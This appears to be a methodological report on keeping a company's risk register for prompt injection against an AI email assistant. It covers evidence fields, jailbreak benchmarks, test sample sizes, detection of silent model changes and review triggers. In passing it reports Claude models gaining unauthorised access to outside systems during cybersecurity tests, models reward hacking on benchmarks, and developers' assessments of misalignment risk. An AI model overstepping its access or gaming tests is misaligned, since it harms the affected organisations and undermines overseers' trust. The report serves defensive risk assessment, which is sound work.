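Row 14b could wait behind many other risks based on its matrix rating, but it is three times the board's limit. Either planned control would bring it under that limit if the assumptions hold. The one-record limit should come first because ordinary software can enforce it, however persuasive the hidden instructions are. The approval step depends on employees noticing bad messages, and nobody has tested whether they stop nine in ten of them.

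## Evidence and confidence

Rows 14a and 14c both have a likelihood score of 1. The score for 14a, the customer service email tool, comes from a test in which 0.1% of attacks succeeded. The score for 14c, the sales team's assistant, is provisional because nobody has run a test. A manager who sorts the register by score will see two equally small risks, although the company has measured only one of them.

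Each entry needs a confidence field beside the risk rating, and an evidence field that gives the grounds for both. A single number can't show both how large a risk is, which helps a company decide what to fix, and how well the company understands it, which helps it decide what to investigate.

The company can define confidence as the chance that a thorough new test would leave a risk score unchanged. It might call 90% or more "high", 60% to 90% "moderate" and anything less "low". These cut-offs are arbitrary, but they let the company check its analysts later. If a third of the high-confidence scores change after thorough testing, the analysts are overconfident.

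A confidence field is useful even though the likelihood field already has a range, because the range is reliable only if its assumptions hold. Claude Opus 4.6's first browser result, 2.06%, had a 95% interval of about 1% to 4%, but a later test found 80.41%. An analyst could have calculated the interval correctly and still had good reason for low confidence, because the first test used only one attacker.

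### What the evidence field records

The field has six parts. The table fills them in for two rows, with invented details.

| Part | Row 14b, desktop sessions | Row 14c, sales assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The company's security team | The supplier's published benchmark result |
| Date | March 20 and 27 | November of last year |
| Version and context tested | March version, desktop, both filters on | An older version that could send email without approval |
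| Attacker strength | Static attacks, up to 10 attempts | Replayed competition attacks, up to 15 attempts |
| Sample size | 500 scenarios with one attempt, 50 with ten | 37 scenarios |
| Distance from the configuration in use | None known | Model version, permissions and approval step all differ |
| *Confidence in the likelihood score* | *Moderate; no adaptive test yet* | *Low* |

Distance is the list of lines in the configuration record that differ between the tested system and the one in use. A list is more useful than a count because one difference, such as permission to send email, can matter more than five others.

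Attacker strength can greatly change a test's result. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that 1,000 randomly assembled attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 18 universal jailbreaks, while 500 attacks built with expert guidance produced 231. All the attacks came from publicly documented techniques, so FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum. Stronger attackers can almost certainly break a model that fails against a weak one, so an analyst learns much more from a failure than from a pass.

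Anthropic recommends that other developers keep similar records. As Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company wants them to state statistical uncertainty, document test configurations and check AI judges against human experts. It also warns that minor design choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice, can change a result.

### What each kind of evidence can show

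| Kind of evidence | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's own tests | Measuring the exact configuration in use | In-house testers may be weaker than real attackers |
| Developers' system cards | Results from strong attackers, often on the day of release | The developer chooses the tests and may use safeguards that customers lack |
| Independent trackers | Comparing many models under the same conditions | The scenarios are generic |
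| Competitions | Finding attacks that nobody had thought of | Success rates depend on who enters |
| Incident reports | Showing that a harm can happen outside a planned attack test | Nobody knows how many cases go unreported |
| Production monitoring | Counting real attacks on the organisation's own system | It misses attacks that it can't recognise |

Most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, collects independent results on 17 benchmarks. iAfrica reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, came last at 94.3%. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* explains that these figures are the chance of compromise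 across 15 different attacks, not in a single attempt.

If the email company's scenario were like the tracker's and the company faced 12 campaigns a year of 15 attempts each, the scenario's likelihood would be about 24% with Argon and nearly 100% with Nemotron. The company's own setup would change both figures, but the gap is wide enough to be a strong reason to prefer Argon to Nemotron. The difference between Argon and Carbon is far too small to guide a choice. The tracker is probably most informative for companies that host an open-weight model themselves, since they start without a supplier's filters and their configuration may be closer to the tested one.

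The tracker also measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash did it 62.8% of the time. One scenario in 25 is 4%, so the 0.8% must average several runs or partial scores. The evidence field should give the number of scenarios and the number of runs.

Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings. It developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, though Nvidia's model still came last on prompt injection. It also runs many of the attack tests in Anthropic's system cards, so if a card and the tracker rank two models the same way, both rankings may come from the same firm's attacks. The source line should therefore name who ran the test as well as who published it.

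Competitions are better at showing that an attack is possible than how common it is. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes a spring 2025 competition in which nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. Every model failed at least once in every category of harm. More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, or about 3.4%, yet the article gives an average success rate of 12.7%, and 27.1% for indirect attacks, so these rates must use different denominators. None of them belongs in a likelihood field, but the successful attacks are worth adding to a company's own tests.

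The number of reported incidents depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It later found the fourth in relevant transcripts that the scan had missed. A wider search then filtered 481 million transcripts down to 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

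Finding all four cases is fairly reassuring, but four is a small sample for testing a search. A method that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The company should be equally cautious about its own logs.

Public incident counts can also be too high, because they can include events in which nobody came to harm. The OECD runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards with machine-written summaries. One record, OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), concerns the publication of a company's report on its risks. An analyst who counted records would include that publication in the total.

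Production monitoring is the only source on the list that shows what attackers do to this company. It counts campaigns and can also correct the assumptions behind a test. If stored email shows attackers rewriting their messages after a reply, the static result for row 14b is too optimistic, even if every attack so far has failed.

### Borrowing results from similar systems

Often no test matches the configuration in use. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) offers an automated way to estimate risk in such cases, covering attacks on machine learning systems in general. The system's owner answers a questionnaire about the system and a chosen attacker. FRAME uses the answers to score how feasible each attack is and how much harm it would do, and takes the attack's success rate from a database of published studies. It combines the three into a risk score from 0 to 10.

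If the database has records that match both the attack and the system exactly, FRAME uses only those. Otherwise it relaxes the matching criteria step by step and sorts the looser matches into batches. The estimate is then a weighted average,

success rate = (w₁ × B₁ + w₂ × B₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …),

where B is the average success rate in a batch and w is a weight fixed in advance, with closer matches weighted more heavily. Suppose FRAME found no exact match for the sales assistant but did find these invented results.

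| Closeness of match | Records | Average success rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family, reading email | 1 | 4% | 3 |
| Other models, reading email | 12 | 20% | 2 |
| Any AI agent | 60 | 40% | 1 |

The estimate is (3 × 4% + 2 × 20% + 1 × 40%) / 6, or about 15%. A direct test of the assistant that found 15% would give the same risk score, although it would be much better evidence. The score's formula has no term for how closely the evidence matches the assistant, so the score doesn't reflect the lower confidence in the estimate.

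The weights also don't account for the number of records. Here a single study has three times the influence of 60 others. Partial pooling avoids this because it gives a result more influence as its sample grows. An exact match has even more influence in FRAME, where one small study of the right system would displace all 73 records that match less closely.

An AI model extracted the database's records from papers, and when Shapira and colleagues checked 50 of them by hand, the average accuracy score was 0.8. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications, so a company with an email assistant may find few close matches. Researchers also have more reason to publish attacks that work than attacks that fail, so rates borrowed from the database may be too high.

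A borrowed estimate is still better than a blank field or an automatic 1. The analyst should copy the level of match into the distance line and assign low confidence at most to a rating based only on looser matches.

### Two results that seem to conflict

Anthropic's September 2026 system card described Claude Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model on Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark. Franco's study, from the research institute AI4I, found Claude Fable 5.1 the weakest of three Claude models against jailbreaks. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have the same weights, so a difference in weights can't explain the conflict.

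| | Anthropic's result | Franco's result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An outsider who plants text in material the model reads | The user |
| What the model has to do | Ignore commands from a source with no authority | Refuse a harmful request from someone it normally helps |
| Product in the claim | Mythos 5.1, for vetted organisations | Fable 5.1, for the public |
| Setting | An agent with tools | Requests for harmful content |
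| Entry it bears on | Entry 14 | A separate jailbreak entry |

Both results can be right. A model can resist prompt injection by treating everything in an email as information rather than instructions. This doesn't help against a jailbreak, which comes from the user, because a model can't ignore its user and still be useful. The products also have different safeguards.

Another result in the system card is harder to reconcile with Franco's because it also concerns misuse by the user. In an automated test of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, the attacker succeeded 4.6% of the time against Fable 5 and 4.5% against Fable 5.1, while Franco's overall rate tripled between the two versions. But Franco's increase came from subjects other than phishing and ransomware. In Anthropic's own tests of longer conversations, the share of safe responses also fell on some of those subjects, from 79% to 65%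 for influence operations and from 96% to 73% for tracking and surveillance.

The email company should not average the two studies, since the average would describe neither threat. If two tests of the same attack, configuration and attacker strength disagreed, the results would truly conflict. The analyst should then give a range that covers both results, with low confidence, until someone finds the cause.

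### A rating that moved on uncertainty

Confidence matters most for catastrophic risks, where nobody can wait for a record of past events. Anthropic publishes reports on the risk of its models causing a catastrophe, including through misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In February 2026, Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible" for Opus 4.6. In April, it still rated the risk "very low" for Claude Mythos Preview but added that it was higher than for earlier models, a change that a register recording only the label would have missed.

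Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason. Anthropic also wrote that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so the new rating partly reflects doubt about the old one.

Anthropic treated doubt differently elsewhere in the same report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks from autonomous systems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that the rating for automated AI research stayed at "low" but with noticeably less conviction, because models now score near the top of Anthropic's best tests. It adds that Anthropic revised an earlier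 chemical and biological rating after discovering an eleven-month gap in a safety filter. This revision corrected a mistake about the size of the risk. Separate fields would let a reader tell these three changes apart.

The misalignment rating rests partly on the claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely". This is supported by four narrower claims, each of them only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into a stronger conclusion is reasonable if they are largely independent. But the first of the four relies on experience with earlier models, which is borrowed evidence of the kind FRAME uses. The report also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which could weaken several lines of evidence at once.

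In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that "low" was the best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. In a register, this is a low risk rating held with low confidence, and the main reason for the rating will weaken as models become more capable.

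A review needs its own evidence field. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, described their review as relatively lightweight, and gave Anthropic the right to veto publication, though Anthropic made no redactions. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support a rating of "very low" for the same threat. A rating can be right even when the published case for it is inadequate, which is why METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed the information and the analysis under separate headings.

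### Should weak evidence raise a rating?

One argument for raising the score of an untested risk is that busy managers read the score and skip the notes, so a risk scored 1 gets no attention. Leaving it at 1 also rewards departments for not testing, since without tests they never find a reason to raise the score. And if the harm would be catastrophic, underestimating the risk is far worse than spending some money on a false alarm. On this view, Anthropic was right to choose "low" even though "very low" was still defensible.

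Raising a risk's score because the evidence is weak makes an unknown danger look the same as a known one, though the two call for different responses. The company might spend $20,000 on controls for the sales assistant when a one-day test would have shown that it didn't need them. The ranking also stops being useful if every new system starts with a high score. A developer that lists the limits of its tests would look more dangerous than one that doesn't disclose them. Weak evidence can also overstate a risk. If testers gave the attacker unrealistic help, better evidence would probably lower the rating.

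Part of this dispute disappears if likelihood is defined as a probability given what the company knows. Suppose the analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that the sales assistant's yearly likelihood of a leak is 2%, and a 20% chance that its approval step hardly works and the likelihood is 40%. The more probable figure, 2%, scores 1, but the overall probability of a leak is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 40% = 9.6%, which scores 2. The calculation itself raises the score for weak evidence, because the likelihood could plausibly be far above 2% but only slightly below it.

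The full probability already accounts for uncertainty, so adding a point to the score for caution would count the same doubt twice. For a catastrophic risk, the extra point would count that doubt a third time, because the board already compares the upper end of the range with its limit. The better policy is to base the rating on the full probability, record confidence separately, and require a test whenever confidence is low and a plausible change in the score would alter the response.

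Row 14c should therefore have a likelihood score of 2 with low confidence, and the next action should be to test the approval step. If employees catch nearly all the planted messages, the score can return to 1. The entry should then state that the evidence improved, so that nobody credits the staff training with reducing the risk.

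## When to review an entry

Even after the company has tested the sales team's approval step, row 14c will have no date by which someone must repeat the test.

A scheduled review happens on a fixed date, whether or not anything has changed, while a review trigger is an event that reopens the entry at once. An expiry date is the day a rating stops being current unless someone has renewed it.

### Why one rule is not enough

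Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A company that adopted each one on release and reviewed its register quarterly could have used all four between two reviews. If a version is equally likely to change on any day of the quarter, the old rating stays in place for an average of six and a half weeks after the change. Monthly reviews would cut this to about two weeks but triple the work, and many of them would find nothing new.

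Triggers can reopen an entry on the day of a change, but only if somebody notices the change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Triggers also miss gradual changes. If the desktop sessions grow from 10% to 40% of the email assistant's work over a year, no single day's change would prompt a review.

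An expiry date works even when nobody notices a change or carries out the review, because the rating lapses by itself. But an owner with 40 lapsed entries may enter 40 new dates without reviewing anything. The company can prevent this by counting the expiry date from the latest test or log search, so that an owner can extend it only by adding evidence. The three rules together cover most of the gaps that each leaves on its own.

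### Which fields a trigger reopens

A trigger rarely makes the whole entry out of date, so the company should decide in advance which fields each type of event affects.

| Trigger | Examples | Fields to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| Version | New snapshot; alias moved; fallback model replaced; unexplained change in outputs | Configuration record, chance of success, likelihood, residual risk |
| Context | New tool or permission; new instructions; different people can place text | Configuration record, likelihood, worst-case impact, split into child rows |
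| Attack method | A published attack beats a similar model on the same surface | Chance of success, attempts per campaign, confidence |
| Incident | A leak or near miss; a sudden rise in campaigns | Campaigns per year, impact, confidence |
| Control | Filter updated or switched off; approval step changed | Residual risk, likelihood, response |

A new model version normally doesn't change how much harm a leak would cause. The analyst should still read the release notes, because an update may switch on a tool that gives the assistant access to more data, and the impact field would then need review too.

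A trigger also applies to every row that shares the changed part. Rows 14a and 14b use the same model version and email filters, so both need review after an update. Row 14c runs on another model and can stay as it is.

New attack methods need the narrowest review trigger because researchers publish them all the time. If every paper reopened the entry, its owner would soon stop reading the papers.

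### Changes behind a fixed name

The first defence against unannounced changes is to request a fixed model identifier and log the identifier returned with each response. This catches an alias that moves to a new snapshot, but not a bug on the supplier's servers or a change to the supplier's instructions. In 2025, the version of Grok on the social network X ran with altered instructions on three occasions. xAI, its developer, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

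Customers can look for such changes by sending the same harmless request repeatedly and comparing the results. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" and asked for a reply of one token, which is a word or part of a word. Some suppliers return the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even without such a change, because of differences in hardware and in the other requests the server is handling. The method therefore averages them over a batch of requests and measures how far the averages have moved since an earlier batch.

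To judge whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, the analyst can mix the two batches, split them at random many times and recalculate the difference each time. If fewer than 5% of the random splits differ as much as the original batches did, the model has probably changed.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 deliberately altered copies of five small models. It could detect a single step of additional training, and it was more accurate than two alternatives, one that compares longer responses and one that repeats 100 algebra questions. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 respectively for the alternatives.

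They then checked 189 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which suppliers offer particular models, every hour, some for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. That is an average of 0.86 per endpoint per year, which would give an endpoint a 19% chance of at least one change in any quarter if changes occurred independently. The rate varied widely between suppliers. Fireworks had 2.2 suspected changes per endpoint per year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none in a combined 6.9 years of observation.

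The company can use these rates to set an expiry date for each rating. If it accepts a 20% chance that the model has changed unnoticed, a rating can last about 95 days at the average rate but only 37 days at Fireworks' rate. Many of the changes may not affect security. In one case, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because the supplier had made a superficial change to how it converted tokens to text. No supplier confirmed the details of any change, although Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly.

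Chauvin and colleagues' 2026 study uses only the text of the reply, because only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers' models, returned probabilities. At the lowest randomness setting, a model nearly always answers a given prompt with the same first token. For a few prompts, however, two tokens are almost tied, and a tiny change in the model can shift it toward one of them. The researchers find these prompts by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those that get different answers, which took fewer than 1,500 requests for most commercial endpoints. To detect changes in the model, they then monitor how often each answer appears, at about a thirtieth of the cost of earlier methods that use only text.

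Another approach compares features of longer texts, such as how predictable the wording is. *You've Changed* (2025) points out that the model may change while the tester is still collecting the sample. The sample then mixes text from two models, so the change may look smaller than it is.

None of these methods shows whether the assistant has become easier to attack. They also can't distinguish new weights from new hardware, and sending a harmless "x" would probably not reveal a change to a filter that acts only on suspicious emails. The company should therefore run a harmless check daily and replay a few known attacks weekly. An unexplained change in the results of either would trigger a proper test.

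### How many tests a review needs

Suppose attacks succeeded at rate p₁ on the old version and the company wants to know whether the new version has a different rate, p₂. The usual approximation for the number of independent tests on each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two equally vulnerable versions would appear to differ one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a true change of this size four times in five.

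| Old rate | New rate | Tests per version |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 30% | 195 |
| 2.72% | 8.19% | 270 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,900 |
| 0.2% | 0.5% | 6,100 |

The second row uses Franco's jailbreak rates for Fable 5 and its point release, Fable 5.1, which had triple the rate. A company running 50 tests per version would detect that increase less than a quarter of the time. A result of "no significant difference" after 50 tests per version is therefore weak evidence that the two versions are equally vulnerable.

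Detecting a change in a low success rate takes many more tests because successes are rare. A rise from 0.2% to 0.5% is only three extra successes per 1,000 attacks. Before paying for 6,100 tests, the company should work out whether the change would matter. If there are 10 campaigns a year with one attempt each, a rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 0.5% would raise the likelihood in row 14a from 1% to just under 5%, which still scores 1. The company could reasonably run a smaller test that would detect a rise in the success rate to 2%, which would score 2.

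These figures are for independent tests. If the team tries each scenario 25 times and results within a scenario are as correlated as in the earlier example (ρ = 0.2), it needs about 1,570 tries in total to learn as much as it would from 270 independent tests.

The conventional 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% chance of catching a real change also suit science better than security. They make a missed change four times as likely as a false alarm, even though a missed change could lead to the loss of customer records and a false alarm takes up a few days of testing. If the company looks only for increases and accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm, about 220 tests are enough to catch the change from 2.72% to 8.19% 90% of the time.

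### Stopping a test early

A tester who runs an ordinary significance test after every batch and stops as soon as the result looks clear will raise too many false alarms. With five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%.

Sequential testing uses stopping rules that allow for repeated checks. In the best-known method, the sequential probability ratio test, the tester first chooses two attack success rates, the old rate p₀ and a higher rate p₁ that would matter. Each successful attack adds ln(p₁/p₀) to a running total, and each failed attack adds ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)], which is negative. The tester concludes that the rate has risen when the total reaches ln[(1 − β)/α], or that it hasn't when the total falls to ln[β/(1 − α)]. Here α is the accepted chance of a false alarm and β is the accepted chance of missing a rise.

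With rates of 2.72% and 8.19%, an α of 5% and a β of 20%, each success adds 1.10 to the running total and each failure subtracts 0.058. The test stops when the total reaches 2.77 or −1.56.

| Successes so far | Conclude that the rate has risen | Conclude that it has not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not possible | After 27 tests |
| 1 | Not possible | After 47 tests |
| 3 | If the third came within 12 tests | After 88 tests |
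| 4 | If the fourth came within 32 tests | After 108 tests |

This takes 50 to 60 tests on average if the true rate is one of the two chosen, compared with 83 for a fixed-length test with the same error rates. Both figures are far below 270 because they treat the old rate as known exactly. The tester must also run the scenarios in random order, since a test that began with the easiest attacks would stop too soon.

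Stopping early can also miss a real rise. If the true success rate were 8.19%, 27 attacks in a row would still fail one time in ten. A company that wants only a 5% chance of missing the rise would need 51 failures in a row before stopping.

### Old attacks and new ones

To compare two versions, the company needs to run a fixed set of attacks on both. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the model or the attacks. A fixed set also makes the comparison more sensitive, because the analyst can look only at scenarios where the two versions gave different results.

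Suppose 8 of 300 attacks succeed on the old version and 20 on the new one, including 5 that succeed on both. Then 3 attacks work only on the old version and 15 only on the new. If the versions were equally vulnerable, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. An analyst who ignored the fact that both versions faced the same attacks would calculate about 2%.

A fixed set goes out of date, so the company also needs a fresh set that it keeps current with recent attacks from its own email, competitions and research. The fresh set gives the better estimate for the likelihood field, while the fixed set shows what the update changed.

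The company should run both sets on the old version before losing access to that version. If the fixed set gives 5% on both versions and the fresh set gives 12% on both, attackers have improved but the update has made no measurable difference. Without the old version's result on the fresh set, the new model could appear to have caused the rise from 5% to 12%.

### Review rules already in use

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* combines scheduled reviews with triggered ones. It is part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Before putting a model on the market, developers that sign must give the EU's AI Office a report on its risks. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe its case for accepting those risks no longer holds.

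The examples of such grounds closely match the triggers for entry 14. They include further training, access to new tools, changes in how people use the model, serious incidents and near misses, and developments that make earlier tests less valid. If the developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For other triggers, the deadline is only "a reasonable amount of time". The report must also list foreseeable conditions under which the developer's justification would fail. An email company could benefit from listing such conditions too, because it is easier to agree on a trigger before anyone has a reason to ignore it.

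Developers must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, if a more capable model will follow within a month, or if the model counts as about as safe as a reference model, or safer.

The exceptions address the common objection that fixed schedules make safety engineers rewrite documents that are still correct. The first exception could leave an old report in place while attackers improve, but the trigger for outdated tests still applies. The Code itself changes much more slowly. The European Commission's *General FAQ* commits the AI Office to reviewing it at least every two years.

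Incident reports have firmer deadlines. After learning that its model was involved, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 10 days for a death. These rules don't bind a company that only uses an assistant, but its register could likewise set shorter deadlines for worse events.

Anthropic's assessments of catastrophic risk have appeared at irregular intervals, with gaps of two and then four months in 2026. Conley and Chang regard the company's public risk reports as progress but note that the reports focus on catastrophic capabilities rather than detailed attack success rates. A new report is therefore a good reason to reopen an entry on catastrophic misuse, but it may contain little that affects entry 14.

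Conley and Chang propose numerical rules for jailbreak tests like Cisco's. A company would track the three attack procedures and three types of content with the highest success rates, and could hold a new release for review if any of those rates rose by more than three percentage points. They chose three points because the widest margin of error for any model in their single-turn test was 2.11 points.

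That margin applies to one model's result on all 2,006 prompts. The margin for a difference between two such results is about 3.0 points, nearly the same as the rule's threshold. The rule also applies to smaller groups of prompts, where the margin is wider. If a group had 200 prompts and a success rate of 27.5%, the rate would rise by more than three points by chance in about a quarter of comparisons between independent samples. With six such groups, at least one would cross the threshold about 80% of the time if their errors were independent. Using the same prompts for both releases would reduce false alarms.

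The threshold is also too high for rare events. A rise from 0.1% to 2% is less than two percentage points, but with 12 single-attempt campaigns a year, it would raise the likelihood from about 1% to 21% and the score from 1 to 3. The email company should set its threshold at the smallest change that would alter its response, then choose a sample large enough to detect that change.

A second Cisco rule requires a manual review of any model whose single-turn and multi-turn failure rates differ by more than 15 percentage points, as they did for eight of the 15 models. The rule is a sensible check on whether one test can substitute for the other, but it doesn't measure risk, because a model that failed 60% of the time on both tests wouldn't trigger a review.

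For ordinary software, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, run by the security organisation FIRST, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a known flaw within the next 30 days. It can update these estimates daily because each flaw has a standard identifier and security firms can watch for attacks on it across many networks. A weakness to prompt injection usually has no such identifier.

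The company can update only the number of campaigns in entry 14 this often. The assumed rate in row 14b is two a year. At that rate, a month with two campaigns would occur by chance about once in seven years, and a month with three or more about once in 120 years, so three in a month would be a good trigger for a review.

### Continual estimation

In principle, software could monitor an assistant and adjust the assistant's risk rating after every interaction. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a model for doing this. The model predicts the AI system's behaviour, measures how surprising the actual behaviour is, estimates which part of the system might be responsible, and then updates its own predictions. It can also change the system's configuration to reduce the estimated risk.

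In one worked example, a medical assistant is asked about taking two drugs together. CENTRY predicts a 96% chance of a cautious answer and a 4% chance of a confident answer without sources. The assistant gives the confident answer. The surprise, defined as the negative natural logarithm of the predicted probability, is −ln(0.04) = 3.22, which is above the alarm threshold of 2.50.

CENTRY then rates three possible causes of the risk from 0 to 1, giving the data 0.977, the hardware 0.011 and the model 0.036. Only the data is over its limit, so CENTRY switches off a doubtful source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer. It predicts that the data rating will fall to 0.02.

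Banerjee and Raju chose all these numbers for illustration. They have not tested CENTRY on large AI systems or benchmark data, and their mathematical guarantees depend on assumptions that a company would have to check. For example, the guarantee on how quickly CENTRY detects a lasting change assumes that the size of the change is known from the moment it happens, which would not be the case for a company facing an unannounced update.

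Surprise is also a poor measure of danger, as Banerjee and Raju acknowledge. In the example, 4% of answers to such questions would set off the alarm even if the assistant behaved as predicted. A leak could also go unnoticed if the assistant sent the stolen record in an ordinary-looking reply. CENTRY represents permissions and human oversight only indirectly, although these largely determine the risk in entry 14.

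Banerjee and Raju describe a narrower monitor that may be more useful for now. It combines many machine-made labels with a few reliable ones to calculate a lower limit for the current rate of harm. The limit remains valid however often the company checks it, so the company can use it to trigger reviews without accumulating false alarms. People would still decide what an alarm means for the entry.

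### Row 14b before and after an update

Suppose the supplier announces a new version on May 18. Because the company uses a fixed identifier, it can test the new version before moving to it on June 1. The one-record limit has been in force since April 20, so each leak now costs about $50,000. The team reruns its fixed set and tries an adaptive attacker for the first time.

The full entry is too long for one line of a register, so most of it would go into the risk detail record that Quinn and colleagues describe. All the details below are invented.

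| Field | Before: March version | After: May version |
|---|---|---|
| Category and owner | Data disclosure; head of customer service | Same |
| Event | An outsider's email makes a desktop session send out at least one customer record | Same |
| Model version | March version, fixed identifier; one older model after a safety block | May version, fixed identifier; same older model |
| Surface and reasoning | Desktop; reasoning on, medium | Same |
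| Tools and permissions | Reads one customer's record at a time; sends to any address without approval | Same; new mailbox search tool switched off |
| Instructions and safeguards | File 7; both email filters on | Same |
| Who can place text | Anyone with the address | Same |
| Fixed set, one attempt | 90 of 500 (18%) | 30 of 500 (6%) |
| Fixed set, 10 attempts | 21 of 50 (42%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |
| Adaptive attacker, 10 attempts | Not tested | 20 of 50 (40%) |
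| Campaigns per year | 2 (range 1 to 3) | Same |
| Chance that a campaign succeeds | 30% | 23% |
| Likelihood per year, both filters on | 45%, score 3 (range 16% to 72%) | 37%, score 3 (range 6% to 70%) |
| Inherent risk, both filters off | 67% | Not retested |
| Impact | $50,000, score 2, while the one-record limit holds | Same |
| Expected loss per year | $30,000 | $23,000 |
| Chance of losing over $5 million | Almost 0%; within the board's limit | Same |
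| Response and status | Mitigate; approval step due in July; open | Same |
| Confidence | Moderate; no adaptive test | Moderate; adaptive test covers only 50 scenarios |
| Last test | March 27 | May 28 |
| Next review and expiry | June 11; June 25 | August 12; August 26 |
| Review triggers | New version, tool or filter setting; unexplained change in outputs; three campaigns in a month; any leak | Same |

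The new chance of success assumes that half the attackers send one unaltered email, which works 6% of the time, and the other half rewrite theirs up to 10 times, which works 40% of the time. The company switched off the mailbox search tool because it could have exposed other customers' messages and undone the one-record limit.

The update reduced the likelihood, but a manager who read only the score would miss this because it is 3 in both columns. When the team also ran the adaptive attacker on the March version, it succeeded in 31 of 50 scenarios (62%). Including that result would have raised the March version's likelihood to 55%, which scores 4, compared with 37% for the new version. The size of the improvement is uncertain because, with 50 scenarios per version, the true fall in the adaptive attacker's success rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 41 percentage points.

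The change log should record two steps, from 45% to 55% because of better evidence and then from 55% to 37% because of the new version. If the team had repeated only its static tests, the likelihood would have appeared to fall from 45% to 21%, and the entry would still have had no estimate of what an attacker who rewrites emails could do.
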